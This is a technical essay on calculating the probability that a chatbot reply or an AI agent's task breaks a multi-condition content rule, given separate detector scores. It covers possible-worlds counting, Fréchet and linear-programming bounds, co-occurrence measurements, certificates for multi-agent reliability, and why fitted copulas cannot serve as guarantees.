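Applying the two-part formula repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. Tammet and colleagues tried it on three chains of reasoning, A, B and C, where A shared one item of evidence with B, and B shared another with C. The probability that at least one chain held was 0.898, but combining the chains two at a time gave 0.832. Combining A and B into a single number discards the record of which evidence they used, including the item B shares with C. The safe procedure is to keep the original conditions until the end and multiply over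 those.

ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, automates this. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, describe programs in which each fact has a probability and all the facts are mutually independent. Every way of making the facts true or false is a possible world. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts, using 1 − p for each false one, and the probability of a conclusion is the sum over the worlds in which it follows. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) identifies this sum with weighted model counting, a standard problem in computer science. With a dose, a missing referral and a child there are eight worlds, and three of them are violations:

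| Dose | No referral | Child | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14 |

They add up to 0.56 again. The same method fixes a problem with the fuzzy operators, which gave different values to two equivalent wordings of the dose rule. Both wordings are true in the same worlds, so both now get 0.42.

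Listing every world is practical for a short policy. Thirteen conditions have 8,192 worlds, and 24 have about 17 million. Larger policies need a shortcut. Kimmig and colleagues start from the separate ways of proving a conclusion and remove their overlaps. In their example, a network has a direct link from c to d with probability 0.9 and a detour with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The detour matters only when the direct link is missing, so the probability that c connects to d is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.94. No known method is fast for every formula, but Kimmig and colleagues store the formula as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes/no choices, and report that this handles tens of thousands of proofs. If a program contains the same fact twice, ProbLog treats the two copies as independent, so a policy writer should enter the dose score only once, however many rules use it.

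When a formula is too large to compute exactly, independent copies can still give a bound on its probability. Gatterbauer and Suciu (2014), in *Oblivious Bounds on the Probability of Boolean Functions*, studied formulas in which the shared condition never appears negated. If the copies keep the original probability, the result is a lower bound when AND joins the parts and an upper bound when OR joins them, so 0.623 was a guaranteed upper bound on the exact 0.56. Changing the copies' probabilities gives a bound on the other side. For OR, the two copies' chances of being false must multiply to at least the original condition's chance of being false, here 0.3. Giving each copy of "dose" a probability of 0.452 meets this requirement and gives a lower bound of 0.436. Both bounds require the underlying conditions to be independent, so neither is guaranteed if doses and missing referrals are correlated.

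### The dispute in neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic AI uses neural networks to estimate the probabilities of individual conditions and logical rules to combine them. Most of its probabilistic systems assume that the conditions are independent given the input, and researchers disagree about whether this assumption is harmful.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, looked at networks that learn from a rule. In their example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Training reduces the loss −log P(rule holds), which under independence equals

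−log(1 − p(red) × p(green))

This reaches its minimum only if one of the two probabilities is exactly 0. The network has to assign probability 0 to a particular light being on, although the rule doesn't specify which one. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that, for any rule, an independent model minimizes the loss only by assigning probability 0 or 1 to enough conditions to guarantee that the rule holds. For the dose rule, it would have to assign probability 0 to a dose or probability 1 to a referral.

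Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that this loss uses only examples that obey the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair of digits only by whether it obeyed the rule. When the training examples included violations, two independent networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Without violations, the networks classified both lights as off every time, even when both were on. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires therefore attribute the overconfidence to the lack of violations in the training examples.

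*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken et al., 2025) describes a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is told only whether they differ. Training on both matching and differing pairs doesn't ensure that it reads the digits correctly, because a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 also gets every label right. In 20 training runs, the model that assumed independence always learned the labels, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits and was highly confident in its wrong readings. A model that reflected the ambiguity would give each digit a 0.5 probability of being a 1. Multiplying these probabilities would then give a 0.5 probability that the digits differ, even for a pair that certainly does.

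A network that scores the four possible pairs jointly can avoid this by giving 0.5 to each of the two pairs that fit the label. When trained with a loss function designed for this purpose, such a network had an average ECE of 6.6% on the digits, against 55% for the independent model. The loss function mattered as much as the joint scores. With the ordinary loss, the same joint network had an ECE of 45%, so a network that can represent calibrated uncertainty may still not learn to do so.

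The other half of the reply concerned what independent facts can express. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires pointed out that rules can build dependent conditions out of independent ones, though they acknowledge that systems with a finite vocabulary can't represent every distribution this way. The dose example needs only three independent facts to produce φ = 0.5:

- The reply gives a dose (0.7).
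- The chatbot would omit the referral if it gave a dose (about 0.76).
- The chatbot would omit the referral if it gave no dose (about 0.23).

Two rules then make "no referral" true if there is a dose and the second fact is true, or if there is no dose and the third fact is true. The probability of a missing referral is still 0.6, but the violation probability is now 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.53. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that such constructions work, but object that the programs people use in practice, especially in shared benchmarks, usually leave out the extra facts.

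In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) list as a misconception the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent. They call independence a modelling choice, and add that the results about uncertainty remain relevant wherever a system imposes it. This seems the right way to settle the dispute, because the theorems are about particular models, while the reply is about what the languages allow.

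Much of the argument is about training, so it matters less once the scores are fixed and calibrated. The 2024 theorem does not imply that a calibrated score of 0.7 is overconfident, because nobody is adjusting the detector to satisfy the rule. The theorem is, however, a reason to check the calibration of any detector that learned from a rule instead of from labels for its own condition. The two-digit example still applies to calibrated scores, because two scores of 0.5 can both be calibrated while their product gives the wrong probability for the formula.

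The reply also applies here, since a company can write the three-fact program above. But the program needs the values 0.76 and 0.23, which the two scores don't supply. To get them, someone has to take labelled replies with these scores and count how often the referral is missing among those that give a dose and among those that don't.

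## Interval bounds when dependence is unknown

Someone without those counts can still calculate the highest and lowest possible violation probabilities. The scores of 0.7 and 0.6 allow 30 to 60 violations in 100 replies, and similar limits exist for any number of conditions.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose a rule joins n conditions with AND, and their probabilities are p1 to pn. Every reply that meets all the conditions also meets the rarest one, so the probability of all n can't exceed the smallest of these numbers. For the lower limit, it helps to count failures. Condition i fails with probability 1 − pi. The probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of these, since the sum counts a reply more than once if several conditions fail in it. All the remaining replies meet every condition. Therefore

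max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

For OR, the probability that at least one condition holds can't be lower than that of the most common condition, or higher than the sum of all the probabilities:

max(p1, …, pn) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn)

The Fréchet bounds put the violation probability for the dose rule between 0.3 and 0.6. They assume nothing about dependence, but they require both scores to be correct for the same group of replies, which calibrating each detector separately doesn't guarantee.

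The Fréchet bounds were known before Maurice Fréchet studied them. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace the lower limit for AND to Augustus De Morgan, who argued that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. They also describe an earlier machine by Charles Stanhope that found the limits for two conditions from the overlap between a wooden slide and a pane of red glass. George Boole published both limits for AND in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854. Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, showed that the individual probabilities alone cannot give narrower bounds for AND or OR.

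The dose example showed that both ends can occur with two conditions. To show this for more conditions, we can place 100 replies in a circle and let each condition cover an unbroken stretch of them. If all the stretches start at the same reply, each lies inside every longer one, so AND reaches its upper limit and OR its lower limit. If each stretch instead starts where the previous one ends, OR reaches its upper limit. Its probability is the sum of the conditions' probabilities if the stretches don't fill the circle, because they never overlap, and 1 if they do. Laying the stretches of replies that fail each condition end to end in the same way brings AND to its lower limit.

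### How wide the interval gets

For two conditions with probabilities p and q, the intervals for AND and OR have the same width:

width = min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q)

The interval's width is the distance from the more decisive score to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For the dose rule it is 0.3, because 0.7 is 0.3 away from 1. The width cannot exceed 0.5, and it is small when either score is close to 0 or 1. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, 90% of someone's friends like math and 30% like chocolate, so between 20% and 30% like both. If the referral detector had returned 0.02 for "no referral", the violation probability would be at most 0.02, whatever the dose detector returned.

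Longer rules can have much wider intervals:

| Rule | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conditions joined by OR, each 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.182 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 steps joined by OR, each 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 4 conditions joined by AND, each 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

The second row could describe an AI agent that takes 1,000 steps in each task, with a 0.001 chance of breaking a rule at each step. Over 1,000 tasks, each step breaks a rule about once. These violations could all occur in one task, or each could occur in a different task, so that every task contains exactly one.

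Assuming independence can give a value near either end of the interval rather than in the middle. In the first row, the value is near the top because rare conditions seldom coincide by chance. For two conditions joined by AND, each with probability 0.01, the interval runs from 0 to 0.01 and independence gives 0.0001, which is near the bottom.

In the last row, each condition fails in 25 of 100 replies. If no two failures coincide, they affect all 100 replies, and no reply meets all four conditions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-agent AI systems, gives the general result that the lower bound for AND is 0 whenever the average probability of the n conditions is at most 1 − 1/n. With ten conditions, the lower bound is above 0 only if the average exceeds 0.9.

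### Bounding any formula

Many rules mix AND, OR and NOT. Boole wanted a general method for deriving the probability of any event from the probabilities of others. The modern version uses the same 2ⁿ possible worlds as ProbLog, but treats their probabilities as unknowns instead of calculating them by multiplication. It finds the smallest and largest total probability of the worlds where the formula is true, across all assignments of probabilities that agree with the scores.

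The extended dose rule forbids giving a dose without a referral and also forbids giving a dose to a child. The score for "the user is a child" is again 0.5. There are eight worlds, with unknown probabilities p1 to p8, and the first three are violations. The last two columns give one solution for each end of the interval.

| World | Dose | No referral | Child | Solution with fewest violations | Solution with most violations |
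|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | yes | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| p2 | yes | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| p3 | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
| p4 | yes | no | no | 0.4 | 0 |
| p5 | no | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0 |
| p6 | no | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| p7 | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| p8 | no | no | no | 0 | 0.3 |

The full program is to minimize, and then maximize,

p1 + p2 + p3

subject to

- p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 = 0.7 (dose)
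- p1 + p2 + p5 + p6 = 0.6 (no referral)
- p1 + p3 + p5 + p7 = 0.5 (child)
- p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5 + p6 + p7 + p8 = 1
- every p is at least 0

This is a linear program, because it involves only sums of the unknowns, and standard software can solve it. The probability of a violation is at least 0.3, because "dose AND no referral" alone has at least that probability, and at most 0.7, because every violation involves a dose, which has a probability of 0.7. The solutions in the table reach both limits. Assuming independence, the probability was 0.56.

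Boole worked by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, credit the linear program to the logician Theodore Hailperin. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, presented the possible-worlds version to AI researchers, who needed expert systems to reason from uncertain statements. The inputs can be rules as well as single conditions. If "gives a dose" has probability 0.7 and "if there is a dose, there is a referral" has probability 0.9, Nilsson's bounds put the probability of a referral between 0.6 and 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the main result of Hailperin and Nilsson as showing that the best possible bounds exist for any formula and can be computed even when the inputs are themselves intervals.

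Other knowledge can be added as constraints. Suppose the chatbot adds a referral to every reply to a child. Then no reply to a child can lack a referral, so p1 and p5 must be 0. But now the program has no solution, because two conditions that never coincide can't have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which total more than 1. Either a score is wrong for this group of replies or the chatbot doesn't always add the referral. Hansen and colleagues describe handling such conflicts by widening the ranges allowed for the scores just enough to restore a solution. Here, letting each score be 0.05 lower is enough.

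Ordinary software can handle programs with thousands of worlds. The R function inferP, documented in *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, computes such bounds. Larger problems need column generation, in which the solver starts with a few worlds, searches for another that would improve the bound, and stops when there is none. Hansen and colleagues report that this works for several hundred statements. But Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that even deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. This remains true when each statement joins at most two conditions with OR.

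### Bounding the pieces separately

A simpler method is to apply the Fréchet bounds to one AND or OR at a time, but this can make the interval too wide. For the extended rule, it gives 0.3 to 0.6 for "dose AND no referral" and 0.2 to 0.5 for "dose AND child". Joining these with OR gives 0.3 to 1, since 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. The correct upper limit is 0.7, because both parts need a dose and only 70% of the replies give one. The bound for OR doesn't account for this shared requirement.

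The lower end can be too loose as well. Suppose a reply breaks a rule if it shows at least two of three warning signs, each with probability 0.5. Each pair of signs has an interval of 0 to 0.5, and joining the three pairs with OR gives 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Bounding the whole formula at once gives 0.25 to 0.75. With these probabilities, 100 replies contain 150 signs. If x replies break the rule, they contain at most 3x signs, and the others contain at most one each. So 3x + (100 − x) must be at least 150, which makes x at least 25. Each reply that breaks the rule also contains at least two signs, so x is at most 75.

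An interval built from pieces always contains the correct interval, but it is too wide when the pieces can't all reach their extremes under the same pattern of overlap. Nilsson also suggested splitting large problems into smaller ones, and noted that accuracy depends on how well the intermediate probabilities determine the final one.

Rewriting the formula sometimes solves the problem. The extended rule is equivalent to "dose AND (no referral OR child)", which mentions the dose only once. The OR has an interval of 0.6 to 1, and combining that with 0.7 for the dose gives 0.3 to 0.7, the same answer as the linear program. This works whenever each condition appears once and the only inputs are the conditions' own scores, because the parts then have no conditions in common and nothing restricts how they overlap. The rule about two of three warning signs can't be written with each condition appearing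 only once, so it needs the full linear program.

### Acting on an interval

A company that blocks replies above some violation probability t can apply the threshold to an interval in this way:

- Block the reply if the lower end is above t.
- Let it through if the upper end is below t.
- Otherwise, gather more evidence.

The threshold depends on the costs of mistakes. If letting a violation through costs m and blocking a harmless reply costs f, blocking is cheaper on average when the violation probability is above f/(f + m). For the dose rule, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.6 and a product of 0.42, three different cost ratios give:

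| Cost of a missed violation | Threshold | Decision from the interval | Decision from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the cost of a wrong block | 0.2 | block | block |
| the same | 0.5 | gather evidence | let through |
| a quarter as much | 0.8 | let through | let through |

Dependence does not affect the decision in two of the three rows, so measuring it is unnecessary there. In the middle row, someone who relied on the product would let through a group of replies, up to 60% of which may be violations.

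Often a decision depends on only one end of the interval. A reply that scores 0.01 in each of 20 forbidden categories has a violation probability of at most 0.20, so a company with a blocking threshold of 0.5 can let it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which someone might take an action if the upper bound on a probability were 0.9 but refrain if it were 0.4.

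The company could gather evidence by sending the reply to a human reviewer or asking another model to judge the whole rule. If the decision can't wait, the company could compare how much worse each choice might be than the alternative. Suppose both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1. If the true probability is 0.3, blocking has an expected loss of 0.7, which is 0.4 more than letting the reply through. If it is 0.6, letting the reply through has an expected loss of 0.6, which is 0.2 more than blocking. Letting it through therefore has the smaller worst-case excess. In general, this method is equivalent to comparing the middle of the interval, here 0.45, with the threshold, here 0.5. A more cautious company could use the upper end, 0.6, and block the reply.

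Nilsson discusses another way to get a single number: choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, the one that adds the least information to the inputs. When the inputs are just the two scores, this distribution makes the conditions independent, so the answer is again 0.42. This is an argument for using the product as a default, but it isn't evidence that doses and missing referrals are independent.

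### Are wide intervals useless?

Bhardwaj and colleagues call the assumption-free bound "right and useless". They consider a chain of agents that succeeds only if every agent does. If each of four agents succeeds 75% of the time, the chain's guaranteed success rate is 0, and nobody could certify a system on that basis. Similarly, a safety team that gets an interval of 0.001 to 1 for every long task can't use the intervals to tell the tasks apart.

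Both ends of a Fréchet interval are possible given the scores, so narrowing the interval requires another measurement or an assumption. Multiplying replaces the interval from 0.001 to 1 with the single value 0.632 by assuming that the steps are independent, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption. Nilsson writes that the width "expresses our ignorance". He contrasts a treatment known to work in half of all cases with one whose effects are completely unknown. The first has a probability of 0.5 and the second an interval of 0 to 1, and reporting 0.5 for both would hide the difference. To narrow the interval without assuming independence, Bhardwaj and colleagues add data on how often the agents succeed together.

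A team can also use a wide interval to decide what to improve. If a better dose detector could return 0.95 for a reply instead of 0.7, the interval for the dose rule would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.60. Alternatively, the team can measure how often the two conditions occur together, because a reviewer can check the same reply for both a dose and a referral. This kind of measurement isn't possible in every field. Mueller and Pearl describe a drug trial in which 10% of patients recover with the treatment and 10% recover without it. The treatment may kill as many as 10% of patients, all of whom would have recovered without it, or it may kill none. The trial's results can't narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

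## Narrowing the interval with measured co-occurrence

For the dose rule, counting how often the two conditions occur together gives the violation probability directly. With three or more conditions, the frequencies of pairs usually don't determine the probability exactly, but they can narrow the interval a great deal.

### What pairs add

Suppose a rule forbids hate, threats and encouragement of self-harm, and each has probability 0.1 in some group of replies. The Fréchet bounds put the violation probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Reviewers then find that each pair of these occurs together in 8% of the replies.

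In 1,000 such replies, each condition occurs in 100 and each pair in 80. Let x be the number of replies with all three conditions. Then

- each pair occurs without the third condition in 80 − x replies
- each condition occurs alone in 100 − 2(80 − x) − x = x − 60 replies

Neither count can be negative, so x is between 60 and 80. The number of violations is x + 3(80 − x) + 3(x − 60) = x + 60, which is between 120 and 140, so the violation probability is between 0.12 and 0.14. Assuming independence would give 0.271, almost twice the upper limit. If a reply broke the rule only by meeting all three conditions, the same count would give a probability of 0.06 to 0.08, compared with 0 to 0.1 from the Fréchet bounds.

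The upper end is a case of the Hunter–Worsley bound, which works by adding conditions one at a time. Hate contributes 0.1. Threats add only the replies that contain threats but no hate, which is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02. Self-harm adds at most the replies that contain it without threats, another 0.02. The total is 0.14. With more conditions, we link each new condition to one earlier condition and subtract the overlap of that pair. The links form a tree, a network that connects all the conditions without any loops, and Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, give the general formula:

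P(at least one) ≤ (sum of all pi) − (sum of pij over the links in the tree)

Here pij is the probability that conditions i and j both hold. Every tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. Kruskal's algorithm finds that tree by adding pairs from most to least frequent and skipping any that would close a loop.

The lower end needs only two totals, the sum of the single probabilities (S1 = 0.3) and the sum of the pair probabilities (S2 = 0.24). In 1,000 replies, that means 300 occurrences of a condition and 240 occurrences of a pair. They fit into the fewest replies when the numbers of conditions per reply are as equal as possible, here 60 replies with two conditions and 60 with three. The general formula is the Dawson–Sankoff bound:

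P(at least one) ≥ 2·S1/(k + 1) − 2·S2/(k(k + 1))

where k is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2·S2/S1. In the example k is 2, and the bound is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, prove that nobody can get a higher lower bound from these two totals.

### Longer rules

Pair frequencies also help with the long OR rules that had very wide Fréchet intervals. Suppose reviewers find that every pair co-occurs exactly as often as independence predicts:

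| Rule | From single probabilities | With pairs at the independent rate | If fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conditions joined by OR, each 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.181 to 0.198 | 0.182 |
| 1,000 steps joined by OR, each 0.001 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.999 | 0.632 |

Nearly all of the narrowing comes from raising the lower limit. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that pairwise independence lowers the upper limit for OR by at most a quarter. The reduction reaches a quarter only in cases such as two conditions that each have probability 0.5, where the limit falls from 1 to 0.75.

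The upper limit falls when pairs of violations co-occur more often than independence predicts. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses a simple tree for a robot's path, linking each time step only to the next. The same tree suits an AI agent that takes 1,000 steps, each with a 0.001 probability of breaking a rule. If half of the steps that break a rule are followed by another that does, the probability that both steps in a neighbouring pair break a rule is 0.0005. The upper limit for the whole task is then 1 − 999 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.50, which rules out the 0.632 calculated by assuming independence.

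The tree formula doesn't use the pairs outside the tree, so its bound can be too loose. In an example from Ramachandra and Natarajan, four conditions have probabilities that sum to 0.87, and all six pair probabilities are known. The best tree gives an upper limit of 0.80, but the true limit is 0.784. The tree bound is the best possible when only a minimum is known for each pair, such as "these two co-occur in at least 8% of replies".

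Each measured pair adds one constraint to the linear program from the previous section, so the program can handle all the pairs together, for any formula. For the rule against giving a dose without a referral or to a child, the scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 allowed a violation probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose reviewers find "dose and no referral" in 45% of replies with these scores, "dose and child" in 35%, and "no referral and child" in 30%. If t is the probability of all three, the violation probability is 0.45 + 0.35 − t. The measured pairs restrict t to between 0.15 and 0.30, so the interval narrows to 0.50 to 0.65.

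### A guarantee from a finite sample

These calculations treat the measured frequencies as exact, but reviewers only ever see a sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues account for sampling error in their certificate for teams of AI agents, where the aim is a floor, meaning a value that the probability of every agent succeeding is very unlikely to be below. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a fixed number of tasks and record which agents succeed on each.
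2. Choose some groups of agents, such as all the single agents and all the pairs, and count how often everyone in a group succeeds on the same task.
3. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency. This type of confidence interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, so its guarantee holds for small samples too. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, divide it among the groups. With ten groups, each interval may miss the true value at most 0.5% of the time.
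4. Use the linear program to find the smallest probability that every agent succeeds, subject to each group's probability lying inside its interval.

With at least 95% probability, all the intervals contain their true values. When they do, the true joint distribution is one of the candidates in step 4, so the minimum cannot be higher than the true probability. This holds however the agents' successes are related.

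Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the procedure to four agents that ran the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

| Groups measured | Possible range if the frequencies were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single agents and 6 pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus 4 triples | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the triples, measured on the same tasks, raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the sample size. If the ten frequencies in the first row were exact, singles and pairs alone would give a floor of 0.508.

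If we define success as an agent breaking no rule, a floor of 0.4116 on the probability of success means that the probability of at least one violation is at most 0.5884. For other violation formulas, the program maximizes the violation probability directly.

A simpler method would have done better on this dataset. All four agents ran on the same tasks, so the 53.3% was observed directly, and an ordinary confidence bound on it would be about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct bound wherever the whole system has run from end to end. The certificate is for cases where nobody has observed the full combination, for instance because each reviewer labels only two or three conditions per reply. Dividing the error among the intervals remains valid if the groups come from separate samples of the same traffic.

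Measuring more groups widens each interval, because each gets a smaller share of the 5% risk. A new group could therefore lower the floor. A team can prevent this by dividing the risk in advance among all the groups it might use. With ten groups measured and the risk divided among 14, the floor was 0.2357 instead of 0.2455.

The intervals also assume that tasks are independent, which may be false for moderation traffic if one user sends fifty versions of the same attack. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a milder case by assuming that the 717 tasks carried only as much information as 478 independent ones, which lowered the floor from 0.4116 to 0.3847. Repeated attacks could reduce the effective sample size much further.

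### Why a fitted copula cannot certify

Engineers often fill in the missing information by assuming a copula, a particular pattern of dependence. For yes/no outcomes, the common Gaussian version gives each agent a hidden score on each task, drawn from a bell curve, and the agent succeeds if its score passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often the agent succeeds, and the correlations between the hidden scores determine how often agents succeed together.

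In the one-factor version, each hidden score combines something all the agents share, such as the difficulty of the task, with something specific to the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues take three agents with hidden scores of

0.8 × shared factor + 0.6 × individual factor

and set the threshold so that each agent succeeds 60% of the time. Each pair then succeeds together 46.5% of the time, and all three succeed 39.2% of the time. Someone who knew only the first two figures could fit this model and report 0.392.

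But the same single and pair frequencies allow anything from 0.330 to 0.465. The lower end follows from the same count as in the hate example. The probability that a given agent succeeds alone is 0.6 − 2 × 0.465 + t, where t is the probability that all three succeed. It can't be negative, so t is at least 0.330. And t can't exceed the probability of a pair, 0.465. These three sets of 10,000 tasks all have the same frequencies for single agents and pairs:

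| Agents that succeed | Lowest t | Fitted copula | Highest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3,305 | 3,921 | 4,652 |
| Exactly two | 4,043 | 2,193 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1,850 | 4,043 |
| None | 2,652 | 2,036 | 1,305 |

No amount of data on singles and pairs can distinguish these cases. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the fitted value, since sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but if the true value is 0.330, the fitted value remains 0.062 too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted value is too high, the chance that its lower confidence bound is valid tends to zero as the sample grows.

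They checked this on 200 simulated samples of each size. A floor is valid if it is no higher than the true probability, and a 95% floor should be valid in about 95% of samples.

| Tasks per sample | Copula floor valid, data from the "lowest t" case | Copula floor valid, data from the copula itself |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The floor from the linear program was valid in every sample of both kinds.

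The left-hand results come from the least favourable distribution possible, in which no task has exactly one successful agent. Real systems probably don't behave like that, so the simulation doesn't measure how often fitted copulas mislead in practice. It does show that a fitted copula can't serve as a guarantee when the only evidence for it is a good fit to singles and pairs. If the true value were above 0.392, the fitted floor would be too cautious instead.

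### The case for fitted models

A fitted copula gives a single number where the program may give a wide interval, and its confidence bounds work properly if the family of models is right, as the last column shows. It is also practical for long rules. In the one-factor model, the agents are independent once the shared factor is fixed, so the probability that all of them succeed is a product averaged over one variable, which is easy to compute even for fifty agents.

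Bhardwaj and colleagues still report the copula floor next to the certified one, as a diagnostic. A large gap between the two suggests that measuring more groups would be worthwhile. A team can also test the copula model on triples before relying on it for ten conditions. In the three-agent example, 1,000 tasks would be enough to distinguish 0.330 from 0.392, because the difference is about four times the standard error. Passing that test would support the model but would not prove that it is accurate for larger groups.

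Partial knowledge of the dependence can also narrow the interval without a complete model. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, points out that analysts often know the direction of an association or a plausible range for a correlation. For the dose rule, knowing only that doses and missing referrals are positively dependent narrows the interval from 0.3–0.6 to 0.42–0.6. If the team is also confident that the phi coefficient is at most 0.5, the upper limit falls to 0.53.

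Another option is to model the dependence within some groups of inputs and leave the dependence between groups open. Iskandar demonstrates this on a decision about inspecting imported animals for disease. One group contains the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and the other contains the test's sensitivity and specificity. In one scenario, the infection rate and outbreak cost are independent, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.85 links sensitivity and specificity. A linear program then optimizes over every possible dependence between the two groups.

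| Assumption | Probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|
| All four inputs independent | 0 to 0.477 |
| Gaussian copulas within and between the groups | 0 to 0.477 |
| Dependence specified within the groups, unknown between them | 0 to 0.525 |

The differences are small because the analysis also allows for wide uncertainty about the infection rate and the outbreak cost themselves. Even under full independence, the interval runs from 0 to about one half. If the inputs were calibrated scores, all of the width would come from uncertainty about dependence.

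The same approach works for a policy whose parts have no conditions in common. Suppose one part forbids giving a dose without a referral, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 for its two conditions, and the other forbids threatening a named person, with scores of 0.2 for "threat" and 0.3 for "names a person". From the scores alone, the probability of violating at least one part is between 0.3 and 0.8. If reviewers measure each part separately, without measuring how the parts overlap, and find probabilities of 0.5 and 0.15, the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 0.65.

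### What the measurements require

To measure co-occurrence, someone has to label the same replies for every condition in a group. A dataset labelled only for doses and a different one labelled only for referrals can't be used to measure how often the two coincide. The labels must also record the conditions themselves, not the detectors' alarms, because two detectors may raise alarms together even when their target conditions don't coincide.

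The replies have to come from the traffic where the company will use the result. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to one mix of tasks, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents, and say that upgrading a model invalidates the certificate. As with independence, the relevant frequency for an individual reply is the one among replies with similar scores, not the average over all traffic. Measuring each score group separately leaves fewer labelled replies for each estimate.

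Measuring how often rare conditions co-occur takes especially large samples. If two conditions are independent and each has probability 0.01, both hold in one reply out of 10,000 on average. Reviewers who label 3,000 replies and find none where both hold can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the joint probability is below about 0.001, which is ten times its value under independence.

The exact program has 2ⁿ unknowns for n conditions. This is manageable for OpenAI's 13 moderation categories, though measuring all their triples would mean estimating 286 frequencies. With fifty conditions, the program would have about 10¹⁵ unknowns. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested at most four agents and suggest certifying larger systems in parts, which would lose an unknown amount of precision. The Hunter–Worsley bound avoids the large program. For fifty conditions, it requires only the single probabilities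 and the joint probabilities of 49 pairs that form a tree.

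## Why detectors calibrated one at a time can mislead together

The Fréchet bounds require two probabilities based on the same information, but each separately calibrated score is based only on its own detector. Of all replies with a calibrated dose score of 0.7, whatever their referral score, about 70% give a dose. Among those that also score 0.6 for "no referral", the share that give a dose could be higher or lower.

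### A ceiling that fails

Suppose every reply from a pharmacy's chatbot either gives a dose or tells the user to ask a pharmacist, never both. "Gives a dose" and "no referral" then always occur together, so every reply that gives a dose breaks the rule. Half of the replies give a dose. Each detector is right about its condition 80% of the time and returns either 0.8 or 0.2. The detectors' errors are independent given the truth, so among replies that give a dose, and among those that don't, a mistake by one detector doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

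Out of 1,000 replies, 500 give a dose. The dose detector returns 0.8 for 400 of these and for 100 of the others, so 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 give a dose. It returns 0.2 for the remaining 500 replies, and 100 of those, or 20%, give a dose. The referral detector's two scores match the actual rates in the same way, so each detector is perfectly calibrated.

| Dose score | No-referral score | Replies | Violations | True probability | Fréchet bounds from the scores |
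|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.941 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 160 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 160 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
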